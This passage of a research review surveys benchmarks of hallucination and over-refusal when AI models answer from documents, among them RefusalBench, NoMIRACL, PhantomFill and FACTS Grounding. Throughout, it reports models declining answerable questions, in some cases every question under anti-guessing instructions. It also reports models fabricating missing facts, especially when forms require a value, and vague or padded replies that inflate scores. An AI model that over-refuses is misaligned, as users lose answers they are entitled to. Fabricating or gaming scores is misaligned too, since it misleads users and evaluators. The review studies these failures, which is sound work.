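In medicine, it is harder to say whether a model should follow a false passage at all. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, give models counterfactual evidence from clinical trials and ask them to compare treatments. A model could earn a high faithfulness score there while recommending a treatment that harms patients.

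### Flaws of graded severity

*RefusalBench* covers more kinds of flaw and varies how serious each one is. It starts with 100 questions that every leading model in the study answered correctly from the original document. Four models then rewrite the question or the document, following one of 176 instructions for introducing a particular flaw. An item enters the test only if all four models approve it. This produced 1,600 items with one document each. A second set of 1,506 items, built the same way from other questions, has ten passages per item, some of them irrelevant.

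Each flaw comes in three strengths. At the lowest strength, a competent reader should still be able to answer, so declining counts as an error. At the two higher strengths, the model should decline and give a code for the reason. The last two columns show how often, on average, nine leading models answered when they should have declined.

| Flaw | Example | Answered anyway, one document | Answered anyway, ten passages |
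|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "The company" could be the British or the Dutch East India Company | 50% | 32% |
| Contradiction | Revenue is $10 million in one place and $12 million in another | 12% | 44% |
| Missing information | The question asks for a chief executive's name, which the text omits | 12% | 57% |
| False premise | The question asks about a "Mars division" that doesn't exist | 4% | 12% |
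| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, and the text gives two people's salaries | 6% | 53% |
| Opinion wanted | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the text gives their dimensions | 10% | 33% |

The jump for missing information matters most for long documents. Models usually detected that the fact was missing when given one document, but answered more than half the time when given ten passages. Faulty items probably explain only a small part of this, since an expert who audited a sample of 30 missing-information items from the ten-passage set rejected about 13% of them.

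RefusalBench separately scores whether a model detects that it should decline and whether it names the right reason. Its main measure, refusal accuracy, requires both. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for one document and the second is for ten passages.

| Model | Declined despite only a slight flaw | Declined a serious flaw | Declined a serious flaw for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
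| Claude 4 Sonnet | 32.2%, 26.4% | 89.1%, 53.0% | 73.0%, 36.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7%, 53.6% | 89.9%, 70.3% | 62.3%, 47.4% |
| o4-mini | 17.8%, 32.9% | 78.5%, 52.1% | 52.0%, 26.2% |
| Nova Premier | 29.3%, 20.7% | 84.3%, 46.3% | 47.9%, 27.9% |
| GPT-4o | 62.8%, 89.1% | 95.7%, 94.0% | 51.8%, 39.9% |

The best refusal accuracy was 73.0% with one document and 47.4% with ten passages. These figures count both answering when the model should have declined and declining with the wrong code as failures. If a tenant asks about something the lease doesn't cover, an answer could cost them money, while a refusal with the wrong code would probably do no harm.

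The second column minus the first better shows whether a model can tell serious flaws from slight ones, since a model that declined at random would have the same rate in both. With one document, the difference is 61 points for o4-mini, 57 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 33 for GPT-4o. With ten passages, it falls to 19, 27 and 5. GPT-4o then declined 94.0% of the questions it should have declined but also 89.1% of the others, so it hardly distinguished between them.

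The detection score obscures this. It is an F1 score that combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of seriously flawed items that the model declined to answer. Two-thirds of the single-document items call for a refusal, so a program that declined every question would score about 0.80. GPT-4o's rates give a score of about 0.84.

The reason codes also overlap. Models almost always declined single-document questions that asked for the wrong level of detail, but 82% of the time they gave missing information as the reason. That isn't much of a mistake, because a city's average income is missing from a text that gives two salaries. RefusalBench treats such confusions as a sign of shallow understanding, but some could come from the overlap between categories.

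The first column doesn't show how often a model declines ordinary questions, because every item in it contains a deliberate flaw, and the models had answered the original single-document questions correctly. GPT-4o's 62.8% shows that small discrepancies lead it to decline. Four of the nine leading models also wrote and approved the items. This may have helped Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest refusal accuracy, although the other two, GPT-4o and Nova Pro, did less well.

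### Passages that a search failed to match

Search systems often return passages that don't answer the question, so a tester can create unanswerable questions without altering a passage. Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, used such failures to build NoMIRACL, a test in 18 languages. Native speakers wrote questions prompted by short extracts from Wikipedia, a search system found up to ten passages for each question, and the speakers judged whether any passage contained the answer. For example, when the question was what the AC button on a calculator stands for, the search returned Wikipedia's article on calculators, which didn't contain the answer.

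NoMIRACL reports two error rates. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions without a relevant passage for which the model says an answer is present. Its "error rate" is the share of questions with a relevant passage for which the model says "I don't know". These resemble the fabrication rate and the over-refusal rate, but the model only has to say whether an answer is present, not give one, so it could find the right passage, misread it, and still be counted as correct.

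Neither rate means much alone. Llama 2 70B labeled an answer as present for every English question that had one, but also for 97.6% of those that had none. Across all languages, Llama 3 8B had a hallucination rate of only 26.8%, but it missed the answer 45.3% of the time. GPT-4 had the best balance, with a hallucination rate of 35.5%.

Some replies were non-answers, which fit neither rate. Llama 2 13B, for example, repeated the question or the instructions in 64.8% of its replies to English questions without a relevant passage.

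Thakur and colleagues also tried three changes to the prompt for a small model, Mistral 7B.

| Prompt | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0% | 25.5% | 65.5 |
| Tells the model that it is an evaluator | 48.7% | 19.2% | 67.9 |
| Repeats the instructions at the end | 55.9% | 10.3% | 66.2 |
| Asks for an explanation before the answer | 30.3% | 33.8% | 64.1 |

The sum barely changes, so the prompts affected how readily the model said yes but not how well it distinguished the two kinds of question.

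### When the context is sufficient

A search can also return passages that are relevant but incomplete. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from the information in it, even if that answer is factually wrong. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the right answer. Contexts that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory count as insufficient.

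They labelled 115 difficult pairs of question and context by hand and tried several automatic methods on them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with 93% of the human labels, so they used it to label three larger sets of questions. The context was often insufficient even in standard tests whose questions all have answers. On Musique, which requires combining facts from several passages, 55.4% of contexts were insufficient. A tester who assumed that every question was answerable would have marked many correct refusals as failures.

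The results on the hand-labelled pairs show what models did in each case. "Wrong" is what Joren and colleagues call hallucination.

| Model | Sufficient: right, declined, wrong | Insufficient: right, declined, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7%, 11.1%, 3.2% | 9.6%, 53.8%, 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1%, 1.6%, 14.3% | 9.6%, 50.0%, 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5%, 4.8%, 12.7% | 23.1%, 61.5%, 15.4% |
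| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8%, 4.8%, 17.5% | 7.7%, 73.1%, 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4%, 3.2%, 25.4% | 9.6%, 55.8%, 34.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable when the context was sufficient and among the least reliable when it wasn't. With only 63 sufficient contexts and 52 insufficient ones, differences of a few points mean little.

Models sometimes answer correctly when the context is insufficient, and they may be doing so from memory. If these answers count as hallucinations because the context doesn't support them, GPT-4o's rate rises from 15.4% to 38.5%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash replaces it as the model with the lowest rate, at 26.9%. On the larger sets, leading models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to knowledge from training, but also found lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, contexts that supplied one missing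 piece of information, and labelling errors.

They also tried to train Mistral 7B to decline by changing 400 of its 2,000 training answers to "I don't know", choosing questions with insufficient context. On Musique, the model then declined only 2.2% of the time, down from 11.8% before training, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Combining a model's own confidence with the sufficiency label worked better. Compared with confidence alone, this raised the share of attempted answers that were right by 2–10% for some models, but it didn't help Gemma on Musique.

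### Reasoning models

AbstentionBench combines 20 sets of questions, including SQuAD 2.0, and more than 35,000 of its questions have no proper answer. Many of the sets have no document, but some use a crude form of the alterations above. Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems, which removed the facts needed to answer it.

In one comparison, two models trained to reason at length declined 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even on mathematics and science, and often invented the missing facts. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems but either did not improve its refusals or made them worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

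The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can identify a problem as unsolvable and still fail to decline. This suggests that the fault lies partly in what training rewards. Kirichenko and colleagues found more evidence for this by testing one family of models after successive stages of training. Refusals generally improved in the earlier stages, then got worse after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The exception was questions with missing context, on which refusals fell sharply in the first stage.

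The 2025 result doesn't carry over to every newer model. In the RIKER comparison, turning reasoning on reduced fabrication for three of the four models. RefusalBench found almost no effect for Claude 4 Sonnet, whose refusal accuracy rose by less than one point with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues compared separately trained models, while the later tests changed a setting on the same model. Together, the results suggest that a model's training matters more than whether it reasons before answering.

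### Traces, disputes and length

When a model answers the original question correctly and fails on the altered one, the tester can attribute the failure to the alteration. Tests with invented names rarely allow such a clean comparison, and they can't show whether a model relies on its memory over the text.

Altering a passage can leave traces. A deleted sentence may leave a gap in the argument, and an added contradiction may seem pasted in. A model could learn to spot these traces without checking the evidence, which may be why software-made questions were so easy in 2018. RefusalBench can generate new items for each test, which stops models from memorising them. But a developer could still train a model on the 176 instructions, and a high score might then show only that the model recognises those patterns.

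People also disagree about what a passage answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of their unanswerable questions and found that 7% were answerable. If that rate holds for the whole test, a perfect reader would lose about 7 points on the questions marked unanswerable, and small gaps between strong models would not show which is better. The opposite error is also common. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators reviewed questions that two datasets had marked "yes" or "no" and judged 9% of one set and 13% of the other unanswerable. One question was whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the passage never mentioned Australia.

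Stricter definitions don't remove the problem. Joren and colleagues say that "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Many readers would accept "France", which would be a reasonable assumption for a model to make.

Most of these tests use short texts. NoMIRACL limited its input to 4,096 tokens (about 10 pages), and Joren and colleagues limited their contexts to 6,000 (about 15 pages). RefusalBench uses at most ten passages. RULER does use SQuAD's questions with texts of 128,000 tokens, but those texts always include the answer.

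RIKER showed that models still often answer when the evidence is missing, at lengths of up to 200,000 tokens. The rates for contradictory and ambiguous passages come from shorter inputs and could be quite different for a long lease. If the lease gives two conflicting rent figures 150 pages apart, a model has to find both before it can report the conflict.

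## What happens when the instruction or the answer form changes

A tester can also keep the document and questions the same and change only how the prompt asks for an answer. This is the most direct way to find out whether fewer hallucinations mean better reading, because the model reads the same text each time. If a new instruction removes right answers along with false ones, at least some of the drop in hallucinations comes from the model answering less often.

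### "Don't make it up"

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, planted facts in text from Balzac's novels and quizzed four models on them. The text came from 38 novels and ran to about 2 million tokens. They summarised it to ten lengths, from 10% to 100% of each model's context window. The facts fitted the story and sat together in one paragraph, which they placed at ten depths for each length. They ran every combination of length and depth with two prompts, for 200 quizzes per model.

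Each quiz had 30 questions of three kinds, apparently ten of each. "Literal extraction" questions asked for a planted fact, and "logical inference" questions asked for a conclusion that followed from the planted facts. The third kind asked about things the story never mentions. A model's "faithfulness" is the share of this third kind that it handled correctly, so a faithfulness of 73% corresponds to a fabrication rate of about 27%.

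The standard prompt instructed the model to infer the most logical answer from the text if the text didn't state one. The second prompt added instructions to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was absent and to make no assumptions, and it ended with "Don't make it up." This table gives each model's scores at its full context length, without and with these added instructions.

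| Model and context length | Extraction | Inference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini, 272,000 tokens | 89%, 72% | 88%, 68% | 73%, 90% |
| Deepseek-v3.2, 128,000 tokens | 99%, 97% | 92%, 94% | 84%, 87% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, 1,000,000 tokens | 99%, 97% | 98%, 99% | 86%, 86% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku, 175,000 tokens | 68%, 67% | 48%, 48% | 78%, 77% |

ChatGPT-5-mini's fabrication rate fell by almost two-thirds, but it got far fewer of the answerable questions right. The tradeoff was better for Deepseek-v3.2, whose faithfulness rose from 86.7% to 91.2% over all ten lengths, while its extraction score fell by less than a point and its inference score rose slightly. The instruction made almost no difference to the other two models.

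Ebrahimzadeh and Salili use the term "safety tax" for ChatGPT-5-mini's drop in extraction and inference when an instruction against hallucination made it refuse questions that the text answers. The drop depended heavily on document length. Their averages imply that at the nine shorter lengths, the instruction raised the model's faithfulness by about 16 points and lowered extraction by about 5 and inference by about 2. At full length, it raised faithfulness by 17 points but lowered extraction by 17 and inference by 20. A developer who tested the instruction only on short documents would have seen a good result and could have badly underestimated the losses on long ones.

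Their other term, "faithfulness masking", refers to a model scoring high on faithfulness because it declines too readily, even when the facts are in the text. The clearest cases come from a second experiment, which scattered ten fact sentences through the full-length text in nine patterns. Each cell here gives the extraction, inference and faithfulness scores on a single quiz.

| Model and placement of the facts | Without the instruction | With it |
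|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini, spread evenly | 100%, 90%, 40% | 70%, 90%, 90% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini, bell curve around the middle | 60%, 60%, 80% | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini, sharper central peak | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku, two clusters | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 100% |

In the first row, the instruction worked roughly as its users hope. In the second, it seems to have made a model with mediocre reading performance decline every question. The last two rows show that masking can occur without any instruction. The paper also attributes ChatGPT-5-mini's zeros in the third row to the instruction, but the model had already scored zero with the standard prompt. Deepseek's trade-off also looks worse here, since its average extraction over the nine patterns fell from 98% to 89%.

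### How far the Balzac result goes

A judge model with an answer key gave one point for a completely correct answer and zero for anything else, including wrong, partly right and missing answers. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili did not count refusals separately, so over-refusal is inferred from lower scores. The inference is strong for the quizzes with 0% on both kinds of answerable question and 100% for faithfulness, because blank replies would have lost the faithfulness points too. It is weaker for the 17-point drop in extraction, which could include some wrong answers. Refusals would have been easy to count, since the second prompt fixed their exact wording.

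The standard prompt pushed ChatGPT-5-mini towards an answer and offered no way to decline, so some of its fabrications may have come from following the prompt. The second prompt changed two things at once, giving the model a way to decline and banning guessing. A third prompt that allowed it to decline but did not ban guessing would have tested whether permission alone could bring most of the gain with less of the loss.

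The drop in extraction is also hard to interpret because the model answered all 30 questions of a quiz in one reply, and each score at full length rests on ten quizzes. If the model missed the planted paragraph in two of them and declined every question, extraction would fall by about 18 points, which is the whole observed drop. The drop would then reflect a failure to find the paragraph, made visible by the instruction, more than caution about individual questions.

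Grading errors are unlikely to explain drops of 17 or 20 points. A human check of 60 replies matched the judge's grades on 59. However, this was a small sample of the roughly 26,000 graded answers, and the judge, GPT-5-mini, was also one of the models tested.

ChatGPT-5-mini mostly declined the right questions, though it also gave up many good answers. Random refusals that cut its fabrications by as much would have left extraction at about 33%, but it stayed at 72%.

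### Counting the refusals

Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, counted over-refusals directly. They asked 13 models 614 questions about 104 reports. Physicians had written the questions without seeing the reports, and 154 questions had no answer in the reports. Sinha and McDonald kept the reports and questions fixed and added worked examples to the prompt, first two answerable questions and then an unanswerable one. The unanswerable one asked about gallbladder stones when the report described a stone in the bile duct.

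Adding the unanswerable example lowered the average fabrication rate from 17.1% to 14.3% and raised over-refusal from 10.5% to 14.2%. To find out whether reading had changed, they split the change in word-overlap F1, scored as in SQuAD 2.0, into two parts:

change in F1 = change on answerable questions answered both times + change on all other questions

The first part covers questions the models chose to answer in both conditions, so it measures reading. It was +0.0001. The second part, which reflects changes in whether the models answered, was −0.0127. The models therefore hallucinated less while reading about as well as before.

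The example made the models decline 272 answerable questions they had previously answered. Of those earlier answers, 76% were reasonably good, with an F1 of at least 0.5. The example also removed 73 fabrications and added 18. Sinha and McDonald report that about three good answers were lost for each fabrication removed.

That ratio looks worse than random partly because three-quarters of the questions were answerable. In relative terms, the fabrication rate fell by about 16% and the share of answerable questions attempted fell by about 4%, so the models could to some degree tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. But they couldn't pick out their own weak answers. The answers they withdrew had averaged an F1 of 0.70, against 0.75 for those they kept, and that difference could be due to chance.

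The evidence covers only one unanswerable example, always placed last. Llama 4 Scout also accounted for 34 of the net reduction of 55 fabrications. Still, the split between reading and deciding is the most useful tool in these studies, and other testers could apply it unchanged to a long lease.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, counted refusals in answers about much longer texts. Software generated a reference book about fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, and five models answered questions about extracts of up to 512,000 tokens. On 5,760 questions about facts that are not in the book, no model fabricated anything. This looks far better than the RIKER results, perhaps because every entry lists the same few attributes, which makes a missing one easy to notice.

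Eliav points out that some of those refusals may have been reflexes, and another set of questions supports this. Each question stated a wrong figure, such as a star's width, and asked whether it was right, when the text contained the correct one. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of these questions at 2,000 tokens but 89.6% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 15.4% at 2,000 tokens and 78.8% at 512,000.

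Yet when the questions asked for a fact, Haiku got 82–87% right at 128,000 tokens in three of the four page layouts, and 38% in the fourth, plain text. The model could usually find a fact when asked for it, but seldom used the text to correct a figure in the question. A tenant might therefore get an answer to "What is the rent?" but a refusal to "The rent is $1,500, isn't it?"

### Forms with required fields

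Software often has a model fill in a form instead of writing a sentence. If a property manager's database requires a pet deposit amount for every lease and the field accepts only a number, the model can't enter "the lease doesn't mention pets".

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested the effect of such fields on 13 models. The models were given 40 social media posts with counts of likes and replies, but not the replies themselves, and asked how people had reacted. They answered in one of three forms. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The second was JSON, a format of labelled fields that software can read, with "insufficient evidence" or an empty value allowed in every field. The third was JSON with required fields and neither option. This table shows how often the models made up a reaction, and most of its figures come from 40 trials.

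| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine small open-weight models, average | 91% | 94% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 went from fabricating in one of 40 trials to fabricating in all 40, although the posts were the same. It could plainly detect that the replies were missing, because it chose the option not to answer every time the form offered one. This is the strongest evidence here that a hallucination rate can change completely without any change in the model's reading comprehension.

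However, only one model showed the dramatic result. The open-weight models already fabricated in 65–100% of prose replies, so required fields had little room to raise their rates. Haiku's rate fell to zero because it rejected the form and explained in prose why it couldn't complete it. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. Those replies are honest, but a program that expects JSON would treat them as errors, so a developer who looked only at completed forms would miss them.

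Usman repeated the test with 20 customer support tickets whose calls had no transcript. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0% of prose replies and 100% of forms with required fields. In all 20 forms, it made up the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed list. The quotation field accepted any text, so the model always wrote that no quote was available instead of inventing one. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which says the model quoted customers it never heard. Counting each form as one fabrication hides the difference between the two fields, so they need separate scores.

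The three Claude models fabricated nothing about the tickets in any form, even though Sonnet had invented reactions to 90% of the posts. General caution doesn't explain this, because all four models filled in every field correctly when Usman supplied the transcript. A model's result on one kind of form may therefore be a poor predictor of its result on another.

Instructions didn't reliably help. When the fields were required, telling six models not to infer sentiment had no effect on four of them, including GPT-5.5, though it stopped the small model Phi-4 from fabricating. With only ten trials per model, this is suggestive at best. Allowing "insufficient evidence" as an answer also did little for most of the small models. Usman tried this with software that restricts a model to valid JSON, and in 203 trials five of the small models never used the option for the three fields that mattered.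 Usman concludes that they avoid it where using it would mean not giving an answer. A simpler explanation is that these models rarely detect missing evidence, since they fabricated just as often in prose.

All of these inputs were short. No one has shown how large the effect is when the model must search a 200-page lease to find that a field has no value.

### Blocking answers from outside the model

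A developer can also put a check between the model and the user. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction to abstain with a program that blocks poorly supported answers, and with both together. The program computes

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3

where *A* is how well three replies to the question agree, *P* is how stable the reply is when the question is reworded, and *C* is how many of the reply's words appear in the context. It blocks the answer if *S* exceeds 0.55.

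The test put 50 questions to three older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Without any intervention, they hallucinated on 30–50% of the questions. The program alone cut this to 18–24%, the instruction alone to 0–6%, and the two together to 0–4%. The program worked badly when two sources disagreed. The GPT-4o models picked one source's answer and stuck to it, so the answer looked consistent and well supported, and the program missed 70% of these false answers.

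With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o also refused 10% of answerable questions, but that is one question out of ten, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 40%. The other 40 questions all called for a refusal, so a program that refused everything would have scored 80% for accuracy. The blocking program alone scored 76–82%. Combined with the instruction, it scored 96–98%, but this was no better than the instruction alone for the two GPT-4o models, and differed by one question for GPT-3.5-turbo. The study shows that an instruction can stop these models from answering, but it has too few answerable questions to measure how often the instruction makes them refuse wrongly.

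### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To compare how honest models are, a test has to give them the same documents, questions and opportunity to decline, with enough answerable and unanswerable questions to measure both over-refusal and fabrication. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a study of how models choose software tools, keeps "None" available in every condition because a form that leaves it out makes abstention impossible. The Balzac prompts and PhantomFill's required fields both changed the opportunity to decline, which is a fair way to study its effect but not to find out which model is more honest.

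A form usually leaves less room for explanation than prose does, which can change the answers too. *Repair, Not Improvement* therefore adds a condition in which the model writes freely but has to stop after one line. Comparing these answers with those on the form isolates the effect of the form, and comparing them with unlimited prose isolates the effect of length. PhantomFill has no such condition, though GPT-5.5's perfect record on the form with a way out suggests that lack of space wasn't its problem.

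The instruction also needs care, because its wording or absence can change how often a model declines to answer. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built *DeclineCraft*, a test that uses questions about the game Minecraft. They report that RefusalBench's prompt, which limits models to the supplied context, makes them decline many answerable questions. Some of the over-refusal that RefusalBench found may therefore come from its prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the test prompts left out the instruction, the model got none of the unanswerable questions right.

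Finally, the scoring has to separate false answers from missing ones. For forms, *ExtractBench* (2026) counts a value as a hallucination if the source doesn't contain it, and a missing value as an omission if the source does contain it.

For the leases, a tester could ask each question in a separate request under four prompts: one with an explicit way to decline, one with a ban on guessing, one with both, and one with neither. If fabrications fell from one prompt to another and over-refusals didn't rise, the model would have become better at deciding when to answer. To claim that it had also become better at reading the leases, the tester would need to show that it got more answers right on the questions it attempted under both prompts.

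## Very short and vague answers in long-form responses

Questions in question-answering tests usually have a single fact as their answer. If a tenant asks for everything they have to pay under the lease, the answer may contain dozens of claims, any of which could be wrong. If each claim has a 0.98 probability of being supported by the lease, independently of the others, the probability that every claim is supported is 0.98 raised to the number of claims.

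| Claims in the answer | Chance that all are supported |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 30 | 55% |

A model could therefore raise its share of fully supported answers from 55% to 90% by making 5 claims instead of 30, without reading the lease any more accurately.

Errors within a single answer can reasonably be treated as independent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, looked for clusters of errors in biographies that GPT-4o wrote from memory. A false claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect disappeared after that. Their calculation compares each claim with the average for its own biography, so it can't show whether some subjects are much harder than others. If some leases are much harder than others, errors will cluster in answers about them, and more than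 55% of 30-claim answers will be fully supported.

### Two ways to score many claims

An all-or-nothing score passes a reply only if the document supports every claim in it. A per-claim score is the share of claims that the document supports. This table shows both scores for some possible replies about the tenant's payments.

| Reply | All-or-nothing | Per-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Two claims, both supported | Pass | 100% |
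| Two claims, one supported | Fail | 50% |
| Thirty claims, 29 supported | Fail | 97% |
| "The tenant has to make regular payments" | Pass | 100% |
| "That depends on what you need to know" | Pass | 0/0, undefined |

The all-or-nothing score is the same whether an answer has one error in thirty claims or one error in two. For this reason, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed scoring each claim separately. They found that even single sentences often mixed true and false information, as 40% of ChatGPT's did.

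But a per-claim score still ranks the complete two-claim reply above the thirty-claim one, and the vague reply ties for first. Neither method accounts for what a reply leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a short, entirely accurate biography of Mary I of England that says she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen.

A reply with no claims has no per-claim score, because the formula would divide by zero. The tester has to leave it out, score it 0% or score it 100%. Leaving it out treats the reply as an abstention, and scoring it 100% rewards the model for avoiding the question.

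Models can also inflate a per-claim score by padding. *Core* (2024) found that popular per-claim measures often give high scores to obvious or repetitive text. If the lease supports five of a reply's ten claims, the score is 50%. Adding ten obvious claims, such as "the tenant must pay rent", would raise it to 75%.

### FActScore and F1@K

The two best-known remedies were designed for open questions, which a model answers without a supplied document. Researchers still used both widely in 2025, and later tests have borrowed from them.

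FActScore asks a model for biographies and checks each claim against Wikipedia:

score of a reply = supported claims / all claims

FActScore = average score over the replies in which the model did not abstain

Declining therefore does not lower a model's average score, and can raise it if the model declines the requests it would answer least accurately. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of requests, and InstructGPT, an older model, declined 0.5%. Min and colleagues presume that declining improved ChatGPT's score. They recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

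The extra figures can matter a good deal. In the results that accompany the software, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *FActScore* (2023), GPT-4 scored 73.1% and ChatGPT 71.6%, so they look about equally good. But GPT-4 answered slightly more often and made 60.8 claims per reply, compared with ChatGPT's 37.0. Combining these figures, GPT-4 made far more supported claims per request than ChatGPT (roughly 39 compared with 22), but also more unsupported ones (14 compared with 9).

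The software also has a length penalty, which lowers the score of any reply with fewer than 10 claims, or about two sentences. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that without it, a reply with one correct claim would score 100%, while a reply with 99 correct claims out of 100 would score 99%. The penalty discourages one-line biographies but gives a model no reason to make more than 10 claims. It would also lower the score of a correct answer to a question like "What is the rent?", which needs only one claim. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), an open-source version of the method, still measures only the accuracy of what models say, not how much they leave out.

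LongFact, a test of long answers to open questions, uses a measure called F1@K that rewards both accuracy and quantity. *K* is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. If a reply makes *C* claims and *S* of them are supported, then, as *VERISCORE* (2024) sets out,

precision *P* = *S*/*C*

recall *R* = *S*/*K*, or 1 if *S* exceeds *K*

F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* is 0

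*LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection* (2024) proposes a simpler measure that adds 1 point for each supported claim and subtracts a fixed penalty for each false one. The table below compares the measures on five possible replies about the tenant's payments, with *K* set to 20 and a penalty of 3.

| Supported claims | Per-claim | F1@20 | Points, with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
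| 2 of 2 | 100% | 0.18 | 2 |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 0.75 | 12 |
| 29 of 30 | 97% | 0.98 | 26 |
| 20 of 30 | 67% | 0.80 | −10 |
| None, because the reply makes no claims | Undefined | 0 | 0 |

F1@K corrects the advantage of the two-claim reply but overcorrects. It scores a reply with ten unsupported claims higher than a reply with twelve supported claims and no errors, though most tenants would surely prefer the second. The points system ranks these two correctly because, as with short answers, a penalty of 3 makes a claim worth including only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. However, points have no upper limit, so a model can keep gaining them by adding accurate claims that nobody asked for.

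F1@K also gives a score of 0 to both refusals and replies in which every claim is false, so it is unsuitable for unanswerable questions.

The choice of *K* strongly affects the result. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on LongFact with *K* at 64 and 66.4 with *K* at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with *K* at 64. If all its replies were alike, each would contain about 39 supported claims. VERISCORE sets *K* to the median number of claims across all the models' replies in a subject area, so a model's score depends partly on how much the other models write.

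*VeriFact* (2025) argues that a fixed *K* ignores the question, and provides reference facts for measuring how much of the right content a reply includes. For the tenant's question, these would be facts such as the rent, the deposit and the parking charge. Cheng and colleagues use a similar method in FACTS Multimodal, a test about images. People list the essential facts for each question, and a judge model checks whether the reply covers them and whether it contradicts anything known. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68.4% of its replies and avoided contradictions in 57.3%. For GPT-5, the figures were 59.9% and 64.7%, so it left out essential facts more often but contradicted known facts less often. Overall accuracy, which requires a reply to pass both checks, was nearly the same, at 46.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 44.1% for GPT-5.

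### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is closer to the tenant's situation because it supplies a document. People wrote its 1,719 prompts, of which 860 are public and 859 private. Each prompt combines a document with a request that calls for a long reply and an instruction to use only that document. The requests include questions, summaries and rewriting tasks in finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. The test leaves out creative writing, mathematics and anything that needs expert knowledge.

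The documents can be up to 32,000 tokens long (about 80 pages), but they average 2,500 (about six pages). The test is therefore more informative about long answers than about long documents.

A reply counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. Three judge models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) each graded every reply, and a model's score was the share of replies marked accurate, averaged across the judges. A model could score well by saying as little as possible, so Jacovi and colleagues added an eligibility check. If all three judges decide that a reply fails to address the request, it counts as inaccurate, even if the document supports every word.

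In one of their examples, the document is a company's annual financial report, and the user asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The ineligible reply is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports that reply, but the reply doesn't give any reasons.

The table shows some of the scores before and after the check.

| Model | Before | After |
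|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| o1-preview | 62.1% | 61.7% |

Jacovi and colleagues describe the reduction as 1–5%, although the average scores in their tables fell by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, so the check can affect a ranking. This change doesn't show which model is better, because the two were within a point of each other before and after the check, and each score has a margin of error of nearly 2 points.

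These drops probably understate how many replies were vague. Every judge must find a reply ineligible to disqualify it, so the check catches only the worst cases. Disqualifying a reply that was already marked inaccurate also doesn't lower the score any further. And because the check sets only a minimum, a reply that gives two of the five reasons for the fall in revenue could pass, with fewer claims to get wrong than a reply that gives all five.

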